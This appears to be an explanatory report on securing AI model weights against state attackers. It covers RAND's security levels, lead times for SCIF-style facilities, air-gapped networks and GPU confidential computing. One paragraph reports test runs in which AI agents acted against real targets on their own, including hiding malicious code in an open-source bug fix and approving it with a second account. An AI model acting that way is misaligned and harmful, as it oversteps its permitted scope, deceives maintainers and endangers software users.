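# Lead times and sequencing of AI security upgrades ahead of capability growth

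## Security levels, lead times and where AI developers stand today

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without restrictions. As models become useful for hacking, weapons research and building further AI, the intelligence services of powerful states have more reason to steal their weights. Keeping these services out takes buildings, chips, vetted staff and working habits that no company can put in place quickly, while the abilities of its models may change a great deal within months. The study of lead times and sequencing in AI security covers how long each protection takes, which ones a developer has to begin first, and what the developer can still do if it has a dangerous model before its defences are ready.

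### Why theft of weights is permanent

An AI company has secrets besides its model weights, such as training data, source code and research ideas. The standard reference, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on weights because so much value is concentrated in them. A rival without the weights has to repeat the whole training effort, and RAND cited costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process).

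Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, such as an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees who work with the model never need to read them in full.

A developer can shut off unauthorised access to a model as long as the weights haven't been stolen. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have ended their access, because a stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines,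 where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing examples from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

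RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and built two matching scales from their answers. The operational capacity scale, from OC1 to OC5, ranks classes of attackers by budget, time, staff and infrastructure, and each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. The security level scale, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection a developer needs against each class.

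| Attacker class and level | Who the attackers are | What the protection adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs | Precautions that any technology company can buy or switch on |
| OC2, SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Faster patching, stronger sign-in, tighter access rules |
| OC3, SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorists, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, fewer people with access, closer monitoring |
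| OC4, SL4 | Capable states in their routine operations | Hardware that protects the weights even when software fails |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated networks, limits on suppliers, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

To assign measures to levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it then scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker to use against an average technology company. Measures against a method start at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method.

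Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

States can afford to keep trying. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press account that RAND cited, and the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Estimates for North Korea, a far poorer country, range from $400 million to $800 million. These sums pay for whole programmes, and a state that already has the tools and access pays little extra to use them on one more target. RAND therefore warned against judging a system's security by what a break-in would cost an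 attacker starting from nothing.

### How the work changes from level to level

Up to SL3, a developer mostly works on software, access rules and monitoring. It patches its systems, reduces the number of people who can read the model weights, and gives researchers interfaces that let them use a model but not copy it. An engineering team can do much of this with products already on the market, and can usually correct a mistake by changing a setting.

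All of this assumes that the underlying software works as intended. State attackers stockpile zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and an intruder with enough of them can bypass the access rules. Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for attackers at OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5.

At SL4, the developer relies on hardware for its critical security assumptions. The main example is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated from the host machine during processing, so an intruder who controls the operating system should still be unable to read the weights. But the developer then depends on chip designers, and fixing a fault in their work may mean waiting for another generation of chips.

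At SL5, attackers also target the hardware and the people and firms that make and handle it. RAND's list of attacks includes tampering in the supply chain, intercepting signals that equipment leaks, planting a recruit among the staff, and even digitally entering air-gapped networks, which are separated from all outside networks. Isolation is therefore necessary but not enough, and SL5 also requires limits on suppliers and protection on the scale of that given to Top Secret material.

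Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that produced the SL5 Standard, a draft set of requirements for this level. She thinks SL5 requires radically simpler computer systems, because every added component gives an attacker another way in. Unlike SL4, it also requires AI companies, cloud providers and the US government to work together. SL5 conflicts with AI companies' business because customers reach models over the internet, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model at all under SL5.

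RAND found that experts agreed much more on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than on what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from traces such as power use or emissions) and large stocks of zero-days were among the most disputed items. A developer that wants SL4 or SL5 therefore has to fund its slowest projects while specialists still disagree about which attacks those projects must stop.

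Waiting probably would not settle the argument. Most persistent state intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced attacks they knew of had never become public. Counts of known cases will therefore always understate the threat. In 2024, RAND advised investing immediately, and well beyond what companies seemed likely to spend on their own.

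### Lead time and the protection gap

A lead time is the time from the decision to start a protection until it works in daily use. It is measured to daily use because a secure building that engineers avoid, or a monitoring system whose alarms nobody reads, protects very little. A long-lead item is a protection that takes years and that nobody can speed up much once the need is clear. A quick win is a protection that can be working within weeks or months with existing tools and staff.

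Developers and governments define capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. The protection gap is the period after a model crosses such a threshold and before the corresponding security is working. If a developer starts work on a protection at date *s*, the protection has lead time *L*, and the model crosses the threshold at date *t*, the gap is *s* + *L* − *t*, or zero if that is negative.

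Suppose a developer decides in January 2027 to build an isolated facility with a three-year lead time, and its models cross the threshold in January 2028. The facility opens in January 2030, leaving a two-year protection gap. Extra money in 2028 would shorten the gap only a little. To avoid it, the developer would have had to start in January 2025, when it could hardly have known the date its models would cross the threshold. By contrast, the developer could wait until December 2027 to start on a new sign-in rule with a one-month lead time.

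A developer can estimate *L* in the formula more reliably than *t*. It can estimate a building's lead time from how long other buildings took, but the date of the threshold depends on the progress of AI research, which forecasters find much harder to predict.

### The position in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies stood at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same story, places both below SL3.

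Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked closely at how the two companies protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe, and that the government should require more of them.

Anthropic disputed this account, saying that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

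The objection has some merit, because an outside reviewer cannot see controls that a company keeps secret and so may rate its security too low. The reviewer also cannot see when a control that exists on paper fails in practice, so the rating could instead be too high. But the objection mainly affects whether the company falls above or below SL3. Anthropic had already publicly answered the larger question of whether it could stop a determined state.

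It did so in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August and has an appendix on the security of weights. Anthropic aims its present protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts two kinds of attacker out of scope: sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days. No developer of leading models meets that higher bar, the company wrote, and it included itself. (Anthropic calls its current standard ASL-3, a step on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which does not correspond to RAND's SL3.)

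The exclusion of insiders may matter as much as the exclusion of states. Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These people are best placed to take the weights. RAND's OC3 already includes disgruntled employees, so a company that cannot promise to stop its best-placed staff probably falls a little short of full SL3. That fits Rosen's description quite well. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner because it relies more on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

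Anthropic's ten listed controls illustrate what work near SL3 involves. They include approval by two people before anyone can reach the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, physical security keys, hourly sign-in for privileged cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual behaviour. Another is a cap on how fast data can leave the network, which helps because the weights are so large. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about 93 days under a cap of one megabit per second, and defenders have that long to notice it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six, so the public cannot judge how well the ten work in practice.

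Small groups can still get into AI developers' systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Getting into a company's systems falls far short of stealing its model weights, but this team was also far smaller than a state operation.

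Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. First, it keeps adding computing capacity at outside providers, whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, models improve faster than defences mature. Third, as the company closes legitimate routes for rivals to extract a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. This third reason complicates planning, because stronger security in one area increases the need for it in another.

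Thiergart's estimate from May 2025, which she made clear was an informal guess, provides a rough baseline for the 2026 reviews. She thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. If that was about right for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies have advanced less than one full level in eighteen months, and that level consists largely of software and access rules. The buildings, chips and staff vetting needed for the higher levels take longer.

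Over roughly the same period the models changed more. In 2025 Thiergart mentioned as news that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs the models took action on their own against real targets. The most serious case was an attempted supply chain attack, one of the methods on RAND's list. An agent offered an open-source project a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, then used a second account to approve the change.

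## Building secure facilities and isolated networks

No existing facility can both make full use of a leading AI model and defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, according to a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Estimates of how long such a facility would take to build therefore have to be based on other kinds of building. The most useful comparisons are SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), where the US government handles its most closely guarded intelligence, and the facilities where it stores nuclear material.

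*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rules for SCIFs, and its first draft concentrates on requirements with long lead times. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to put SL5 into force within six months of deciding to do so. No company can put up a large shielded building in six months, so the building must be finished before the company decides.

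### From the decision to the first day of use

The government's rules for SCIFs, issued under Intelligence Community Directive 705, put security approvals before design. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), planners should agree their security plans with the accrediting official, who will later approve the SCIF, before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. For military projects, the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) adds a concept approval, which certifies that the SCIF is clearly needed and that no existing one could serve instead.

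A presentation from the Society of American Military Engineers (2026) gives the order of the early steps. Planners assess the risks, begin a construction security plan, fill in checklists on the building and on radio leakage, and obtain concept approval before they write the documents that invite bids. The security plan covers matters such as who may enter the site and how the builders protect their drawings. The owner cannot award a construction contract until the accrediting official has approved this plan.

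An AI company also needs land, permits and a large supply of electricity, and security affects the choice of land. Planners have to find out who occupies the neighbouring buildings, because a listener next door can pick up weaker signals than one farther away. A fenced compound with controlled gates counts as an extra layer of security, and if the accrediting official agrees, the walls may not have to withstand as much.

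Published durations for the separate stages are rare. Plante Moran, a consulting firm, says in its article *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) that an ordinary SCIF can take several years to go from construction to accreditation. Some of the delay comes from waiting for parts. In *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play*, Bryan Construction warned that sound-rated doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive, and advised owners to order them before the design is final. The window for doing so is fairly narrow, because the government wants the security plans agreed before anyone orders materials.

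Accreditation consists of site inspections and a review of design, construction and testing records. Guidance from NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, requires accreditation to be complete by the day the builders hand the building over, so that the unit can move in without delay. The builders therefore have to collect the evidence as they work.

### Walls, shielding and alarms

Much of a SCIF is ordinary building work. The standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs, with staggered joints, sound-absorbing fill, and sealant along the top and bottom. If secret material is left in the open and no other layer of security surrounds the room, builders add steel mesh or plywood to slow a break-in. The walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, because a gap above a false ceiling would let sound escape and people get in. Floors and ceilings have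 to meet the same standard as the walls.

This shell is difficult to keep continuous because every pipe, duct and cable makes a hole in it. Vents larger than 96 square inches generally need bars or grilles, electricity should enter at a single point, and utilities that serve other parts of the building may not normally pass through. A data centre needs far more power and cooling than an office of the same size, so it has more and larger holes to protect.

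TEMPEST is the government's name for the study and control of signals that electronic equipment leaks through the air or along wires, from which an eavesdropper may recover information. The basic defence is to keep equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets apart from all others. Where a specialist's review recommends it, builders also line the room with metal foil, fit steel doors with conductive gaskets, and filter the power lines. The shield must be electrically continuous across the walls, floor, ceiling and doors.

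SCIFs on military bases inside the United States usually need only to separate equipment, while those off base, near foreign organisations or next to private tenants may need full shielding. Most AI sites would be in the second group. The SL5 Standard requires radio shielding regardless of location, as well as shielded cabinets around the racks that process the most sensitive models.

To limit costly changes, the Department of Defense wants the TEMPEST review to begin during planning. Adamo, a firm that advises on SCIF projects, wrote in *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* that a room with poor shielding has no quick fix, and that the owner may have to remove a layer of drywall and add more foil.

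How quickly guards must respond to an alarm depends on how the occupants store their secrets. If they lock everything in approved safes when the room is empty, guards have 15 minutes. If material stays in the open, guards have 15 minutes where another layer of security surrounds the room and 5 minutes where none does. Operators can't lock running servers in safes, so a data centre would probably count as open storage, for which the SL5 Standard gives only the 5-minute limit. A remote site with cheap power would then need its own guards to respond in time.

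Cables that leave the secure area may need a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms. The government requires these conduits only for unencrypted traffic, and the Department of Defense advises designers to avoid them where possible because they need inspections. The SL5 Standard requires them even for encrypted traffic from the systems that hold weights. Designers need much less conduit if they keep those systems inside one perimeter.

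What a late addition costs depends mainly on whether builders have to open the shell.

| Feature | Adding it to a finished building |
|---|---|
| Motion sensors, door alarms, badge readers | Fairly easy |
| Fences and controlled gates | Easy if the site has enough land |
| Sound-rated doors | Possible, after a wait of up to a year |
| Protected cabling | Possible, but harder if the routes are long or crowded |
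| Radio shielding | Builders must open walls, floors and ceilings |
| Entry points for power and cooling | Builders must reroute services that the machines depend on |
| Records of who built the shell, and how | Nobody can reliably recreate them |

### The uranium store at Y-12

Public records cover the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from an early design to first use. The facility is a reinforced concrete building, about 300 by 475 feet, that stores containers of bomb-grade uranium in racks.

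The original design, for which planners had a detailed cost estimate by September 1999, relied partly on an earth mound, or berm, for protection. In 2000 the planners switched to a design without the berm, expecting it to cost less over its lifetime, adapt more easily to new threats, and avoid a special foundation that threatened the schedule. In June 2001 the contractor, BWXT, estimated that the new design would cost $144 million to build. Within months BWXT realised that it would cost much more, but nobody redid the comparison. In September 2001 security reviewers from Sandia National Laboratories concluded that both designs were adequate but that the new one was less effective. The site office recommended the new design anyway, and BWXT spent over a year on a new conceptual design that then went through eight major revisions.

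The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Design of the Uranium Storage Facility at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2004) found that the change was unlikely to achieve any of its three aims. The new building was 75 percent larger and still needed a special foundation, which would take twice as long to construct as the original one. It also needed up to four times as many security staff, which would cost up to $3.6 million more a year. The auditors estimated the avoidable construction cost at $25 million or more, but the project's managers disputed that figure.

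| Stage | Earlier estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | January 2005 | 2004 |
| Cost | $144 million | $549 million |
| Testing before first use | Two years | About 16 months |
| Moving the uranium in | 13 months | 90 days |

The later figures for the start, the cost and the move come from NS Energy, a trade publication. Its start date may include early groundwork, and the nearly fourfold rise in cost, from $144 million to $549 million, may partly reflect a wider scope. The 90 days were the target of an accelerated plan, which managers expected to save about $26 million in security costs.

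The Y-12 National Security Complex reported in *Y-12 replaces “Fort Knox” as standard for security* that its storage depot for highly enriched uranium was dedicated on 29 September 2008. That month, Scientific American reported in *New U.S. storage depot for the highly enriched uranium in nuclear weapons* that two years of testing remained, but the first uranium arrived at the end of January 2010. The project took more than ten years from the 1999 cost estimate to that delivery, including about five years of design and redesign, four years of construction, and 16 months of preparing the finished building for use.

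Y-12's Uranium Processing Facility, a neighbouring project, has fared worse. It was to cost $6.5 billion and be in full operation by 2026, but the estimates have since risen to $10.35 billion and 2034, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. An early design mistake left the building too low for its equipment, and raising the roof by 13 feet helped add $540 million to the cost, Government Executive reported in *Contractors Slammed for Uranium Project's Ballooning Expense* (2013). Across the nuclear weapons agency's 16 major ongoing projects with approved budgets and schedules, GAO counted a combined delay of 30 years by June 2025, up from 9 years in 2023.

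A company could probably build faster than these projects suggest. AI developers and their suppliers build data centres regularly, and they do not have to meet the safety rules for nuclear material. But a uranium store is easier to secure, because its contents stay in place and few people need to enter. An AI site needs a large power supply, thousands of networked machines and researchers who use them every day.

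The five years of design may be the most relevant part of the record, because the Y-12 planners lost that time mostly by changing their minds about what they were building. An AI company could do the same, because the SL5 Standard is a preliminary draft. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether the systems that hold weights need a separate rack, room or building. Which ICD 705 rules apply also depends on whether the company wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. A company that settles these points before it hires architects will avoid the kind of delay Y-12 had, but it risks building to requirements that later change.

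### A network with no outside connection

Under the SL5 Standard, a developer does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped SL5 Network. The network may join several sites over encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Every room with access to the network must follow the building rules, so a research office in San Francisco would need shielding and alarms too.

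The weights of the protected models stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks inside the SL5 Network. Training, running and fine-tuning a model require direct access to its weights, so they happen in an enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. Researchers cannot try out code interactively in an enclave, so they experiment in the wider SL5 Network. AI models that carry out their own research also work there, in confined environments with limited privileges.

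Each weight enclave must fit in a single facility. Enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly over a network, and hardware at the edge of each one limits how fast data can leave. Because hardware enforces the limit, it should hold even if an undetected intruder controls the software. Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

This limit could rule out training spread over several sites. If a developer wants the theft of 2 terabytes of weights to take about a year, the cap has to be about 500 kilobits per second, and it also applies to the developer's own traffic. When sites train one model together in the usual way, each site calculates how every weight should change, and the sites exchange these corrections, known as gradients. A full set of gradients has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the weights. A single exchange would take about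 a year, and a training run needs many thousands. Even with the gradients compressed a thousandfold, each exchange would take almost nine hours.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites could get around the problem by running reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchanging gradients once a day on physical disks. A 100-day run would then have only about 100 exchanges, so the training method would have to change a great deal. They leave open whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough against attacks by states to make the disks unnecessary.

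Unless somebody finds a way to split a protected training run across sites, one site has to hold all the chips and power for the largest run the developer wants to protect. The developer has to commit to a size when it chooses the land and power supply, years before it knows how large that run will be. If the site turns out too small, the developer cannot simply use capacity at another site to make up the difference.

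The cap also depends on a model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. At 500 kilobits per second and four bytes of text per token, about 16,000 tokens can leave each second, roughly the output of 300 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second. That could be tight even for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only combined results. Their draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the SL5 Network, which rules out serving the public from it. They mainly have in mind a company that gets value from its models by automating its own AI research.

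### Retrofitting or building new

An owner can turn an existing building into a SCIF. The government accepts walls of brick, concrete or cinder block if they meet its strength standard, and an existing site may already have its permits and power. But builders have to put up barriers between themselves and any staff still working there. Bryan Construction noted that many organisations have no backup SCIF and may need to renovate in phases or move out temporarily. For a data centre full of expensive chips, the interruption could cost more than the building work, because shielding a hall means opening its walls, floor and ceiling around the machines.

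Portable and shared rooms may ease the shortage of secure office space. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, described a Pentagon programme for mobile SCIFs that would add accredited workspace faster than fixed construction alone, and Plante Moran pointed to secure suites that companies can rent. However, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that manufacturers' claims of ready-to-accredit units may be inaccurate. Researchers could use such rooms to connect to an SL5 Network, but the rooms provide far less power and cooling than training needs.

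The Institute for Progress proposes starting with a government study of which existing sites could be retrofitted. Small pilot facilities would follow, which could run models but not train them from scratch. They could also house a model that was found, after training, to need protection. Full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. This order lets the builders find design mistakes while they are still cheap to fix, but it delays the largest sites, which have the longest lead times.

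Retrofitting looks reasonable for offices and small halls that only run models. For large training sites, a developer would do better to include the features that are slow to install in data centres it is already about to build, even if it does not yet intend to operate them at SL5. It could give a hall a continuous shell, bring in power and cooling at a few planned points, and leave space for shielding and guards. Thiergart and colleagues call this early preparation "optionality". The company may never recover the money, but preparing costs much less than rebuilding a hall already full of chips.

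### Self-certification or government accreditation

In the government's system, a site security manager inspects the building work, keeps the records and reports violations, and a separate accrediting official decides whether the room passes. The SL5 Standard gives that decision to the company's chief security officer or to the site security manager. The same person could therefore supervise and approve the work while employed by a company that loses money every month the site stands idle. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

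An AI company may be unable to get a SCIF at first, because a SCIF needs a government sponsor and a company that protects its own commercial models may not have one. Plante Moran described a similar problem for small defence contractors, which cannot win classified work without a SCIF but cannot justify paying for one without the work. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to plan how to speed up the construction and accreditation of commercial SCIFs.

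Government oversight has weaknesses too. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees how contractors protect classified material on an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, and GAO warned that the agency risks carrying existing problems over into a replacement system. Because the agency's work covers contractor sites in general, the warning is only weak evidence about SCIF accreditation. ICD 705 is also an awkward fit for data centres. Owners need a waiver to exceed its standards or to fall short of them, and Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may require an updated version with additions for AI.

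Independent accreditation still seems worth the extra time for a site meant to stop the most capable states, because those states may try to plant devices or recruits during construction, and a company's own staff are unlikely to notice what they have missed. A developer without a sponsor can still write a construction security plan and keep the government's checklists and inspection records from the first day. Without those records, an outside inspector would struggle to find out who had worked on the building. Keeping them would not guarantee later approval, since the accrediting official normally reviews the design before work begins.

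## Redesigning chips and servers to protect model weights

Guarding a building does little to stop an intruder who has taken over the software on its servers, or a dishonest technician with a pass. AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do the enormous number of multiplications a model needs. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs. Each server also has an ordinary processor, the CPU, which runs the operating system and sends instructions to the accelerators. Engineers call the CPU and its software the host. In a normal server, anyone who controls the host can read the weights, because the host loads them onto the accelerators.

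Confidential computing, the main hardware protection at SL4, takes that access away from the host. It depends on circuits that a supplier has to design into the chip long before the developer receives it.

### From a key in the chip to a running model

Protection begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key into fuses on each H100 GPU and uses the matching public key to issue a certificate for that chip, according to a 2023 company post. Anyone can then check that a message signed with the private key came from a genuine H100.

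When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware (a device's low-level software) signed by NVIDIA. It also takes digital fingerprints, called measurements, of the firmware and settings it is running, and signs them to produce an attestation report. The owner of the weights compares the report with the expected values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the chip's certificate. On an air-gapped network, the owner must use a local copy of the revocation data, which may be out of date.

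If everything matches, the owner releases the key that decrypts the weights. Until then the server holds only encrypted files, so a machine with altered firmware gets nothing useful. But a signed program with a dangerous bug also passes the check. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that attestation shows which code a machine loaded but cannot show that the code is correct.

The hardware then has to keep the decrypted weights away from the host. Recent CPUs from Intel and AMD can run a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and encrypt its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory with a hardware firewall. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a staging area that the host can access but not decrypt. Newer systems also encrypt data sent between GPUs, which matters because a leading model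 is too large for one chip.

| Step | What has to be true of the host | What has to be true of physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | Nothing | Nobody copied the key at the factory or can extract it from the chip |
| Attestation | The CPU's own signing keys are still secret | Nobody can recover those keys by tapping the server's memory |
| Release of the decryption key | The software in the protected virtual machine handles the key properly | The same as for attestation |
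| Isolated memory | The CPU really separates the protected virtual machine from everything else | Nobody can probe the memory inside the GPU package, which the H100 does not encrypt |
| Encrypted links | Nothing, if both ends are sound | An attacker may record the traffic but cannot decipher it |

AMD's design is meant to protect against whoever runs the host software, but it assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically. The primer notes that, oddly, these are usually the same company when customers rent machines in a commercial cloud.

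### How long a security feature takes to reach customers

Thiergart and colleagues list the features that a developer should write into its contracts for accelerators: a built-in key and the circuits that protect it, memory isolation that the accelerator controls, encrypted links, attestation, checks on all code before it runs, and resistance to tampering. Chip designers must include these features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. They take years to develop, and a customer who requests them after tapeout can only influence a later chip. The SL5 draft doesn't say how long each stage takes, so NVIDIA's history is the best available guide.

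NVIDIA's work on confidential computing grew out of protection for films. Its chips could already hold decoded video in a region of memory that could output only to the display, and engineers saw that a similar method might protect other data. For the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100, they built a partial version in firmware that kept data secret but not code, and did not stop an attacker from altering either. NVIDIA filed patents on confidential computing in 2021 and 2023, according to a conference presentation by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026).

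Full protection needed new circuits, including one that hides most of the GPU's control settings from the host. The engineers requested these late in the H100's hardware development, and the design teams managed to fit them in. Late requests can evidently succeed when the supplier wants the feature and already has most of the components. An outside customer with an unfamiliar requirement would probably get less flexibility.

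NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, but its protected mode also needed new firmware, driver changes and a service to verify attestation reports. Selected users got early access in July 2023, and NVIDIA used the following months to improve speed and harden the driver. The general release came in February 2024, according to the release notes (NVIDIA, 2024), and the company publicised it in April.

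Cloud customers had to wait longer. In November 2023, Microsoft invited customers to sign up for protected H100 machines on its Azure cloud (*Preview*, 2023). In September 2024, it announced that anyone could rent them (Hande, *General Availability*, 2024), about three years after the first patents and two and a half years after NVIDIA announced the chip. Even then, Microsoft recommended the machines for small and medium-sized models.

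NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, speaks of an "annual cadence" of new chip generations, Signal Integrity Journal reported. A new feature can still take longer than a year to arrive, because chip companies develop several generations at once. A feature requested too late for one tapeout waits for the next, and a change to the basic architecture may wait for the one after that.

### NVIDIA's three generations

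Confidential computing reached larger groups of GPUs one step at a time.

| Hardware | Announced | Working protection | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100), one GPU | March 2022 | General release in February 2024, Azure in September 2024 | Not applicable |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | After the one-GPU version | Available by August 2025 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200), one GPU | March 2024 | August 2025 | Not applicable |
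| Blackwell, eight GPUs | Described in August 2025 | Outside tests by June 2026 | Encrypted |
| Rubin, a rack of 72 GPUs | January 2026 | Hardware due from partners in the second half of 2026 | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's first general release allowed only one GPU in each protected virtual machine, which ruled out leading models. When NVIDIA extended the Hopper version to eight GPUs, it removed the encryption on the links between them to improve performance. Most of its customers wanted to keep a cloud provider's software away from their data, so this was probably a sensible trade for them. Developers worried about spies with physical access would have kept the encryption, but they are a small part of the market.

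Blackwell restored the encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), published in August 2025, described a mode that protects up to eight GPUs and the links between them. But NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed only a one-GPU mode for Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025), so a planner who relied on the white paper would have expected the feature too early. Outside engineers were running the eight-GPU mode by June 2026, about five years after NVIDIA's first related patents.

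NVIDIA launched its next-generation platform, Rubin, in January (CRN Asia, *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026). According to StorageReview, it is the first platform to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across an entire rack. NVIDIA was still increasing production in July 2026. On the H100, almost two years passed between the announcement and the general release of the protected mode. The same delay would put the release of Rubin's protected mode at the end of 2027, but NVIDIA may well be faster because it now has two generations of firmware and drivers to build on.

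All these dates show when customers could switch the protection on, but not whether any leading developer runs its largest models with it. A large training run also spans many racks, and the links between racks need the same protection.

### The cost in speed

A GPU in protected mode still calculates at full speed, and loses time mainly when data has to cross a protected boundary. Early measurements of the slowdown therefore varied widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the protected mode slowed most typical queries on an H100 by less than 7 percent, and large models hardly at all. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 handled 45 to 70 percent more work with protection off, in tests that repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU. Each swap meant encrypting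 and decrypting a whole model.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, traced the losses in more detail in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by running the same models on the same eight-GPU server with protection on and off. Each instruction from the CPU to a GPU took about 16 microseconds with protection and about 3.5 without. They then imitated one step of a language model with 181 separate instructions, which took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When they bundled the whole step into one submission, protection made it only 4 percent longer.

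| Work on Blackwell GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model with well-configured software | About 1 to 3 percent |
| Running a model with unmodified software | 30 to 40 percent |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 percent |

As the first two rows show, a company that switched on the protected mode in an emergency, with unmodified software, could need roughly 45 to 65 percent more GPUs to serve the same customers. If its engineers had already adapted the software, the company would barely notice the change. They can do that work now, on chips the company already owns, whatever it later decides about SL5.

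The loss of speed is harder to reduce in training, because all of it comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. With a loss of 10 to 13 percent, a run that normally takes 100 days would last 10 to 15 days longer. But Asad and Grunseid trained models of just over 40 billion parameters inside one server and did not measure traffic between servers, so the figure for a leading model could be quite different. For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speed close to that of unencrypted operation across a rack but gives no figure.

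### The weak point beside the GPU

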